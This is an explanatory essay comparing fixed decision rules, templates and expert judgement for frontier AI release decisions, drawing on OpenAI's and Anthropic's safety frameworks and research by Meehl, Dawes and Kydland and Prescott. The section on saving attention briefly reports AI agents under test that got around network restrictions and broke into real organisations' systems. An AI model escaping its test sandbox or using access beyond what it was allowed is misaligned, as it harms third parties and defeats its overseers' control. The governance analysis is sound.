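# Fixed decision procedures and case-by-case judgement in AI risk management

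## What are decision algorithms and decision templates?

A decision algorithm is a procedure, fixed in advance, that turns stated inputs into a decision without anyone weighing the particular case. A bank that turns down every loan applicant below a certain credit score uses one. A decision template is a fixed set of questions, evidence and sign-offs that every decision must go through, but people still make the decision. A research ethics board uses one when its members review every proposed experiment using the same form. In case-by-case judgement, someone decides each case by weighing whatever seems relevant to it, with no procedure fixed beforehand.

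Courts, hospitals and banks have used such procedures for decades. More recently, companies that build advanced AI systems have written their own to decide whether a new system is safe enough to release.

A clerk with a printed table can run a decision algorithm. The word "algorithm" here does not imply a computer or refer to the AI system itself. Decision theorists describe a decision rule as a function from observations to actions. A rule with one test and one limit, for example, holds the system back if the score *s* is at or above the limit *t* and releases it if *s* is below *t*, regardless of anything else about the case. Such a procedure is also consistent, which a committee may not be. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), the psychologist said that an algorithm given the same problem twice returns the same answer.

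### Four forms, from automatic rule to open judgement

Most real procedures lie somewhere between a pure algorithm and pure judgement. For AI releases, four forms cover the range well enough. An automatic rule is a decision algorithm that nobody has authority to depart from. A rule with an override is a decision algorithm that an authorised person may override, which means deciding to depart from its result. A template structures a judgement that people still make. In open judgement, people decide each case with nothing fixed in advance.

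Forensic psychologists have built tools of all four forms to estimate how likely a person is to commit violence. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, break the work into four steps: choosing the risk factors, scoring them, combining the scores and producing a final estimate. They sort the tools by how many of these steps the designers fixed.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide fixes every step, and the assessment ends with the score. It was meant to replace existing clinical practice altogether. The Classification of Violence Risk is a rule with an override. It fixes the factors, how they are scored and how the scores are combined, but a professional is advised to review the result, because a rare fact about a person can matter a great deal and will never appear on a list built from common ones. The HCR-20 is a template. The assessor marks each listed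 factor 0, 1 or 2 (absent, possibly present, definitely present) and then forms a view without adding up the marks. A single factor can be enough to call someone high-risk. A clinician working by open judgement has none of these aids. Even then some structure is usually present, as *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out, but it varies from clinician to clinician and perhaps from patient to patient.

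These tools produce estimates, so someone still has to decide which score leads to which consequence. Virginia's legislators did this in their law on sexually violent predators by naming the instrument and the cutoff score a person must reach before the commitment process can continue. The cutoff makes the tool a decision algorithm for that stage, and people can return to using their judgement at the next. Many procedures combine algorithms and judgement in this way.

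The scale also applies to AI releases, but the statistics behind the scoring tools mostly do not. Researchers derived the tools from established links between measurable traits and later violence. AI developers cannot derive a score this way because they have no comparable record of past releases that includes catastrophes.

### The terms of an AI release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets a computing threshold for these models. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a frontier model as one built for general use and trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later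 fine-tuning.

Deployment means making a model available for use, either to a company's own staff (internal deployment) or to outsiders (release). A company can release a model to everyone at once, in stages, or only to customers it has vetted. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on release.

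Before either step, developers usually run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Safeguards are measures that keep such abilities from doing harm. A developer can restrict who gets access to the model, monitor what users do with it, protect its files from theft, and train it to refuse certain requests.

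A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe a level of ability. A risk threshold instead states an amount of risk, such as the probability of a given harm. Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

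### The parts of a rule

Any rule for a release decision has a measure, a threshold and an action. It also needs someone to apply it, and someone who may set it aside or change it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for release decisions, illustrates all of these parts, and people exercise judgement at each of them.

OpenAI puts each new model through automated tests that stand in for real danger. Its staff choose the tests and the conditions, which include the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available software for letting it use tools and work in steps. A team that picked weaker conditions would get a lower score from the same model. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because later techniques may draw out more. Before any testing, someone also had to decide what to measure.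 The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It no longer covers persuasion.

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. These descriptions are qualitative, but OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are test scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. OpenAI then uses what it calls "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has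 reached that level, taking into account factors such as how sound the tests were.

Companies can also treat uncertain results differently under identically worded thresholds. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document it wrote to meet its legal duties, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they were. Another company could treat the same results as a pass.

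The required action looks firmer. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, though deciding what is sufficient again takes judgement. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what they would be. This halt is about as close as the document comes to an automatic rule.

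The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person can accept any remaining risk and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

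Overriding a rule leaves it in place for the next case, whereas changing it affects every later case. In *Problems with Rules*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) recommends "legitimate rule revision", in which officials and citizens may make a rigid rule less strict. At OpenAI, revisions to the framework go through the same process as release decisions, from the advisory group to the chief executive. So the chief executive, who decides cases under the framework, can also approve a new one, subject to the board. This power affects how binding the thresholds are more than their exact wording does.

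On this reading, the Preparedness Framework is a template that contains thresholds. An earlier policy at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar structure. According to the extracts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if it had crossed them and the required safeguards were in place. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made "the ultimate determination" and shared it with the board and an oversight trust before going ahead.

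A fully automatic rule would still require judgement, but people would exercise all of it earlier, when they chose the test, the limit and the consequence.

### One release decision in four forms

Suppose a company tests its new model's hacking skill on 20 serious flaws that researchers recently found in web browser code, and the model writes a working attack for 13 of them. The company must now decide whether to release the model. The company and its numbers are invented, but OpenAI built a 20-flaw test of this kind for Astra, the model it judged in September 2026 to have reached its Critical cyber threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

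Under an automatic rule, the company writes down the limit and its consequence months in advance. If the model has 10 or more successes, the company does not release it until the model's safeguards block 95 out of 100 harmful requests from a fixed set. This model had 13, so its release is delayed. An engineer reads off the score and no executive takes part, because staff made the real decision when they chose the number 10. An outsider who has the rule and the score can check the outcome in a minute, and one with access to the model and the test can run it again. It is much harder to check whether 20 browser flaws were a sensible stand-in for danger. A count of successes also leaves out other things that testers notice. During OpenAI's test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which would not have affected the outcome under a rule that only counts successes.

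With an override, the rule and the score stay the same, but the head of safety may depart from the result if they give written reasons. For example, the testers might find that 5 of the 13 attacks had appeared online before the model's training. The model may have been remembering those, so the score that reflects its skill is closer to 8, and the head of safety could release it. If the model had scored 8 to begin with, the head of safety could still hold it back because of something alarming in the test logs. A company worried about commercial pressure could allow overrides only for holding a model back. Outsiders can check how often overrides happen, in which direction and on what grounds if the company records and publishes them, which may not happen. In violence risk assessment, Skeem and Monahan found that little is known about how often clinicians modify a tool's estimate or how they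 justify doing so.

With a template, a result of 13 out of 20 doesn't decide the release by itself. It goes into a file, and nobody may approve the release until the file is complete. In OpenAI's version, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each to the safeguards against it, state how well those safeguards work and assess the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other terms, such as access for vetted security researchers only. An executive makes the decision, and two executives could follow the procedure with the same file and decide differently. An outsider can check whether the company answered every question, whether the right people signed, and whether the published reasoning is coherent. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for major releases,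 though it may redact or summarise them. It also keeps a written justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so anyone who could read it would know what to watch for after the release.

Open judgement requires only that somebody decide. The executives meet, one of them reports the 13 out of 20, and they discuss a rival's coming launch, waiting customers and the security chief's unease before they choose. They may choose well, but because they didn't have to answer any particular question, nobody can later point to one they skipped. An outsider sees only the release and whatever explanation the company offers.

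In all four forms, how much outsiders can check depends on what the company discloses. SB 53 has required some disclosure since January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the most advanced developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and that the law extends protections for whistleblowers. Readers can therefore compare a company's stated procedure with its own account of a release and look for discrepancies.

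## Why do organisations decide by fixed procedure?

Organisations had fixed procedures long before outsiders wanted to check them. A shop or a ministry faces more choices in a day than its managers can think about, and a procedure lets staff settle most of them quickly.

### Saving attention

The economist Herbert Simon argued that plentiful information makes attention scarce. He, James March and Richard Cyert built a theory of organisations around that scarcity. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* describes two remedies from this work. Senior people make decisions that limit what people below them have to consider, and the organisation divides its work into tasks small enough for one person to keep track of. March and Simon treated a routine as a learned response to a defined stimulus, so the person following it no longer searches for options. Levitt and March (1988) likewise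 observe that people in organisations match procedures to situations more than they calculate choices.

Cyert and March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), found that buyers in one American department store priced ordinary stock by dividing its cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest figure ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $12 sold for $19.95. Cyert and March's model of the buyers' rules predicted the actual price to the cent for 188 of 197 invoices. The buyers didn't have to estimate demand for each item, which left them free to deal with the goods that weren't selling.

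Managers use accounts to ration attention too. Jonaityte and Warglien describe a 1954 study by Simon and colleagues of the accounting departments of seven organisations. Managers there used the figures partly as a scorecard and partly to decide which problems to look into. They chose the problems by the "principle of exception", leaving results alone when they were in the usual range and stepping in when they fell outside it.

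AI developers have the same difficulty, because tests of their models produce more text than anyone will read. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. By then, AI agents under test had got around network restrictions and compromised parts of two companies' systems. A rule requiring engineers to stop a test until they could explain any unauthorised traffic would not have depended on their recognising its significance in May, but it would probably also have stopped many tests over trivial faults.

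When a procedure directs attention to one thing, less is left for others. Cyert and March noticed that firms often handle conflicting goals one at a time, for instance by smoothing production first and satisfying customers afterwards. A company that sets a launch date before it considers safeguards is also taking its goals one at a time, and the order strongly influences what it decides.

### When does a rule pay for itself?

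A procedure that saves effort on each case also takes effort to write. Kaplow (1992) used this trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* to compare two kinds of law. Lawmakers decide what a rule permits before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard permits afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at "excessive" speed is a standard. Kaplow treats the law's level of detail as a separate question, so a law with forty exceptions is still a rule if lawmakers wrote all forty beforehand.

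Suppose that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 each time. The units could be days of staff work. The totals are then:

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 20 |
| 4 | 104 | 50 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 |
| 50 | 150 | 510 |

The two cost the same at ten cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. The break-even number is the extra cost of writing the rule divided by the saving on each case, here 90 divided by 9.

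Fixed rules also save effort for the people who have to comply. A driver who knows the limit is 55 needn't guess what speed a judge will later call excessive. Knowing the requirements in advance matters for AI because safeguards take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body whose members include frontier developers, notes that measures against biological or cyber risks may need considerable resources and lead time before deployment. Engineers who know months ahead which test result will call for which safeguard can start work on it. If they don't learn what the executives consider adequate until the release meeting, they may have a finished model with no safeguards ready.

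On this reckoning, rules seem to be the better choice when releases are frequent. For example, a developer that released four models every seven weeks would reach ten releases in a little over four months.

But this calculation holds only if the rule written for the first release still fits the tenth. A new model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for when writing the rule, or models may score so high on the old tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Suppose the developer has to rewrite its rule after every four releases, at a cost of 100 each time. Each release then costs 26 under the rule and 10 under the standard, leaving aside the small cost of writing the standard. The rule is cheaper only if a rewrite costs less than 36. A rewrite might cost that little for a smaller, cheaper version of a model the company has already tested. This is much less likely for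 a model that can do something new, because the developer must first work out how the new ability could cause harm and how to measure it.

The calculation also leaves out mistakes, which in AI may matter more than the costs it includes. Suppose a rule leads to one more bad release in every hundred than careful review does, and each bad release costs 1,000. The rule's mistakes then add an average of 10 to the cost of every release. This brings the cost of applying the rule to 11 per release, and it never becomes cheaper than review, however many models the company releases. If a bad release would be a catastrophe, the cost of staff time hardly affects the result. If reviewers make more mistakes than the rule, however, counting mistakes favours the rule. Kaplow's comparison therefore gives a developer a decent reason to use rules for repetitive work, such as deciding which models need a full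 set of tests, but little guidance on releasing a model unlike any before it.

### Deciding before the pressure arrives

Stock exchanges halt trading by fixed rule because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, prices can move faster than people can think. The exchanges therefore choose the stopping level in advance, while everyone is calm. In the United States, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 share index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Without the rule, an official would have only minutes to decide, under pressure from brokers and certain that someone would lose money either way. Saving staff time is not the reason for the rule, since crashes are rare enough for a committee to consider each one. The rule replaces judgement only in the decision to halt trading, and the pause gives traders and officials time to judge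 what to do next.

Whoever sets the trigger level still has to allow for how people respond to a rule they can see. China introduced similar halts in January 2016. Trading would pause if the market fell 5 per cent and close for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. A common explanation is that traders who expected a halt sold faster, for fear of being unable to sell later, and so triggered it.

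A launch poll also settles in advance what happens when experts disagree. Before a rocket launch, a controller asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that nobody has to win an argument. This rule suits cases where each person knows about one part of the machine. If one engineer out of ten has seen a faulty valve, a majority vote would go nine to one for launching, even though the nine know nothing about the valve.

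Letting any station stop a launch causes some needless delays. If ten stations each have an independent 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, about 18 per cent of sound launches will be held up. That is acceptable when a delay lasts a day and a failed launch could kill the crew, but it would be harder to accept for every small update to a chatbot. A poll also protects only against the problems the stations check for, and NASA managers had repeatedly waived a launch constraint before the Challenger accident in 1986.

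How much of this applies to AI depends on the decision. A release decision usually takes days or weeks, so the shortage of time that justifies trading halts is mostly absent. There is still commercial pressure, because customers are waiting, a rival may launch first, and the company has already paid for the model. Shortage of time is a better argument for automatic stops on AI agents that are already running, since they can do a lot before people have time to discuss whether to intervene.

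The launch poll has no close counterpart in OpenAI's procedure, where the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop a model's training or deployment, rather than just ask for a delay. They also want evidence that someone has used or tested that power. They base this on a comparison of fifty older institutions, not on any measured effect on AI companies. A launch engineer has a gauge with an agreed limit, but someone polled about a new model may have only an uneasy feeling about the test logs. A developer that gave that person a veto would be relying on judgement, but it would have fixed in advance whose judgement can stop the release.

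### Distrusting one's later self

Precommitment means limiting one's later choices in advance because one expects to be tempted or pressed to choose badly. The social theorist Jon Elster took the classic example from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song but knows that it will make him steer towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any orders he gives later. He does this because he expects his preferences to change and trusts his present ones more, not because he lacks information.

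A company cannot bind itself with a release policy unless someone outside the company can enforce it. Elster grew more cautious about applying the story of Ulysses and the mast to institutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that people who write constitutions often mean to bind others rather than themselves. A chief executive's release policy may likewise bind the staff and the next chief executive more than the one who wrote it.

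Besides guarding against temptation, precommitment can help when other people predict a decision-maker's choices and act on those predictions. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can make a policymaker with steady goals and good information do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

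One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if houses do go up, it is better to protect them with dams than to let them flood. Kydland and Prescott give no figures, so the ones here are invented:

| Builders | Government | Result for the public | Result for the builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Build houses | Builds dams | −5 | +3 |
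| Build houses | Builds no dams | −8 | −6 |

Once the houses exist, the public's outcome is −5 with dams and −8 without them, so the government builds the dams. Builders foresee this and expect +3, so they build the houses, and the public ends up at −5. If the government could bind itself never to build dams, builders would expect −6 and stay away, and the public would end up at 0. The government would then never have to apply the rule. But if someone built anyway, keeping to the rule would leave the public 3 worse off than building the dams, so builders may doubt that the government would keep to it.

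Builders don't have to be certain that the government will refuse to build the dams, however. If they believe it will refuse with probability *p*, their expected gain from building on the flood plain is 3(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below one third. They will therefore stay off the flood plain even if they think the government is only 40 per cent likely to refuse.

Kydland and Prescott give the general condition for two periods. Let *S* be the value of the whole outcome to society, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in the first and second periods, and π₂ the policy in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats *x*₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

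(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0.

Someone planning from the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

The first factor, ∂*x*₁/∂π₂, measures how much people change their early decisions when they expect a different policy later. If it is zero, this argument gives the government no reason to commit in advance rather than wait. That would be true of a problem that involved only rain, because the government's plans don't affect how much rain falls on the flood plain.

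The same reasoning changed how economists think about inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A policymaker who decides afresh each time is therefore tempted to raise inflation above what people expect. People learn to expect the higher inflation, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* also applies the idea to bank regulation and taxes.

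Kydland and Prescott mention that their argument also holds for a dominant company whose competitors anticipate its decisions. In an AI company, the staff could do the anticipating. If a policy forbids release until certain safeguards work, but product managers expect the chief executive to release the model anyway once it is finished, they have little reason to put engineers on the safeguards early. The model is then ready before the safeguards are, and a release with hurried protections may look like the best choice left. Managers who believed the ban would have assigned the engineers earlier. This is an inference from the theory, and its strength depends on how much staff plan around what they expect executives to tolerate. Uncertainty about a model's skill at hacking is a reason to test well and perhaps to be cautious, but it does not give this kind of reason to decide early, because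 the skill does not depend on what staff expect executives to do.

To make such a rule believable, Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For instance, they suggest that Congress might pass rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. An AI developer releasing four models every seven weeks would release about sixty during a two-year delay, so it would need either a much shorter delay or a few limits broad enough to last. The emergency exception is also a problem, because the executive who wants to depart from the rule may be the one who has the power to declare the emergency. The dispute over Anthropic's commitments also concerns how tightly a developer should bind itself.

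### Better decisions and safer excuses

A procedure can also protect the people who decide. Officials who treat two similar applicants differently have to explain why, whereas officials who apply the same rule to both can defend their decisions by pointing to the rule, even if it is mediocre. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn from professional judgement to strict calculation mainly when outsiders distrust them and are strong enough to challenge them. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, the agency that builds the dams in Kydland and Prescott's example. From 1936, federal law required the expected benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's estimates, and government economists responded by developing increasingly uniform methods of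 estimation.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how, as auditing spread through British public life, organisations rearranged their work so that auditors could inspect it. The auditors often examined the internal controls instead of the work itself, so an organisation could pass such an audit without doing its job any better.

One way to tell the two kinds of reason apart is to ask whether an organisation would keep the procedure if no outsider could ever learn how it decided. The department store would still want its pricing rule and the launch team would still want its poll, but a rule used mainly to answer critics would lose its purpose. The test can mislead in cases of precommitment. The government's refusal to build dams works only if the builders know about it and believe it, so publicity helps produce the better result.

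The Frontier Model Forum expects thresholds set in advance to help developers prepare before a hazard appears and to make internal decisions more efficient, which would improve those decisions. It also expects thresholds to create accountability, and warns that without them choices about safety measures may become "more ad hoc". Accountability could improve decisions if outsiders find errors and the company has to correct them. If outsiders can only confirm that the company followed its own procedure, accountability mostly makes the decision easier to defend. The Forum offers arguments for these benefits but does not compare developers with and without thresholds.

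The Forum's view of which thresholds to use shows how a procedure can meet one of the two aims without the other. It calls capability an indirect proxy for risk, but sees capability thresholds as an effective compromise, partly because developers can measure a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk. That may well be the right choice, since a limit on a number nobody can estimate wouldn't stop anything. But an executive can defend a release by pointing to the measurement, even when it missed the danger. A company might hold back any model with 10 or more successes on a hacking test. Suppose its new model scores 9, but something in the logs alarms the testers. An executive who releases the model can say that it passed, while one who holds it back has only the testers' alarm to justify the delay to customers and investors.

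## When do fixed rules do better than expert judgement?

The executive in that example has to judge whether the score or the testers' alarm better indicates danger. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1920s, when researchers first tried to predict which prisoners would break their parole. Nearly all their evidence concerns patients, students, prisoners and job applicants, and none of the main studies covered AI releases.

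### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 early studies in which experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success at college or a return to crime. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

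In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) call prediction by human judgement the clinical method and prediction by a fixed procedure, such as an equation, the mechanical method. The two methods differ in how they combine facts, which can come from any source, so an equation can include a psychologist's rating of a patient's anxiety.

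*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians' judgement. Mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, roughly half, neither was clearly better. Meehl put the clinicians' share lower, at no more than 5 per cent, in a 1996 preface quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The usual gain in accuracy from a formula is therefore modest, but when neither method is clearly better, the formula is still preferable if it costs less than the expert, as it usually does.

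Recht (2025) argues that the formula's advantage over expert judgement is true almost by definition when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and researchers score predictions only on average. Suppose, for example, that 100 applicants have identical records and 70 of them will pass the course. A formula that predicts a pass for everyone gets 70 right. An interviewer who predicts that 30 will fail, but can't tell which, will on average be right about 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, or 58 in all. To beat the formula, the interviewer must be right about more than 15 of the 30, which takes knowledge that isn't in the records.

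### Even crude formulas predict well

In most of these studies, a statistician chose the weight on each factor to best fit past results. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked how much the weights mattered.

One of Dawes's examples came from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where teachers had rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale. Dawes tried to predict those ratings from three facts in the students' applications: an entrance test score, college grades and how selective the college was. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 when tested on students who weren't used to fit it. When Dawes put the three facts on a common scale and added them up, the correlation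 was 0.48. The committee's figure covers only 23 of the students, because its rating scale changed from year to year, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Three other comparisons had similar results. In each, researchers also built a formula that imitated the judge, using statistics to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor and then applying those weights in the same way to every case. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights. They drew 10,000 sets for each comparison and fixed only the direction, so that a better test score always counted in an applicant's favour. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

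| Prediction | Judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings, by the Oregon committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

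In every comparison, formulas built to imitate people's judgements were on average more accurate than the people themselves. In the comparison with clinicians, the formulas beat 26 of the 29. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation, which is that people judge so inconsistently that it seriously harms their accuracy. Formulas with random weights did about as well, so the judges' own weights added little beyond showing whether each factor should raise or lower the prediction.

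People still had to know which facts to look at. Dawes describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded a set of features for each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. The features they had recorded did predict survival when a statistical model combined them, which showed that the doctors had identified useful information but combined it badly.

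Dawes knew of one published case in which experts did better than formulas that imitated them. Forty-three bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right for 74 per cent of the firms, while the formulas were right for 72 per cent. Lewis Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios and found that 72 per cent of the formulas then did better than the officers they imitated. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right for about 80 per cent of the firms.

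### Noise and the size of errors

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, whereas bias is a shared error in one direction. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each miss and taking the average, which splits neatly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements, a measure of their spread. The equation follows from writing each judgement as the truth plus a constant bias *b* plus a random part *e* that averages zero. The squared error is then (*b* + *e*)² = *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Over many judgements, the middle term averages to zero and *e*² averages to the square of the noise, so the mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared.

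A fixed rule with a small bias can be more accurate than unbiased experts whose estimates vary widely. Suppose the right answer to a question is 40, and experts' estimates average 40 with a standard deviation of 10. Their mean squared error is 0² + 10² = 100. A rule that always gives 45 has a mean squared error of 5² + 0² = 25, and it is usually closer to the right answer than an expert's estimate, even though it is never exactly right.

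A company can also reduce noise without writing a rule, by averaging the judgements of several experts. If *n* experts judge independently, the squared noise of their average is 100/*n*. That is 25 for four experts, the same as the rule's error, and about 11 for nine.

Averaging experts' judgements reduces noise much less when the experts make the same mistakes. If each expert's squared noise is 100 and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the squared noise of the average of *n* judgements is 100 × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

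| Method | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| A rule that is always off by 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Average of four independent experts | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Average of four experts, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0 | 7.9 | 62.5 |

If each expert's error has a variance of 100 and the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, averaging their estimates cannot bring the mean squared error below 50, however many experts are included. Colleagues who read the same summary and hear the boss speak first will tend to make similar errors. Averaging also leaves any shared bias unchanged. If four experts all lean 5 points too low but their errors are otherwise independent, their average has a mean squared error of 50, with 25 from variance and 25 from bias.

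Real rules give the same answer to the same case every time, but the size of their error differs between cases, so assuming that a rule is always off by exactly 5 is generous. A rule that is off by 2 in nine cases and by 40 in the tenth has a mean squared error of (9 × 4 + 1,600)/10, or about 164, which is worse than a single noisy expert's. The argument for a rule therefore depends heavily on how well it does in unusual cases.

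### The broken leg and the overruled test

Meehl gave the standard example of an unusual case. Suppose a formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for a statistician to have included them in it, but a broken leg is unmistakable and would clearly keep the professor at home.

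Meehl worried that clinicians would treat too many cases as exceptions like the broken leg. Overruling a formula for a yes-or-no outcome improves accuracy only when the formula is more likely wrong than right. If the formula is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds that it is wrong in any given case are 1 to 9, so the fact that prompts the override must be more than nine times as common among the formula's mistakes as among its successes. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a good feeling about an interview probably does not. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better at the same task.

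*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines how hires turn out when managers override a test. It covers 15 firms that were hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that marked each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. With the test in place, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. The economists judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of all workers in these jobs left within 99 days.

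Using the test led the firms to hire workers who stayed just over 25 per cent longer. The economists could compare hires made with and without the test because the firms introduced it at different places at different times.

The exception rate measures how often managers overrode the scores. Each pairing of a hired applicant with a better-scoring one who went unhired counts as an exception, and the total is divided by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose four green (best-scoring), four yellow and two red (worst-scoring) applicants compete for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and one yellow makes two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for the yellow. Hiring both reds and one yellow would make 18, the most possible, so this manager's exception rate is 2/18, or 11 per cent. The average rate in the data was 22 per cent.

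Managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner. In the firms that measured output per hour, the economists found no sign that these workers got more done. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. The economists therefore conclude that many overrides came from bias or mistakes.

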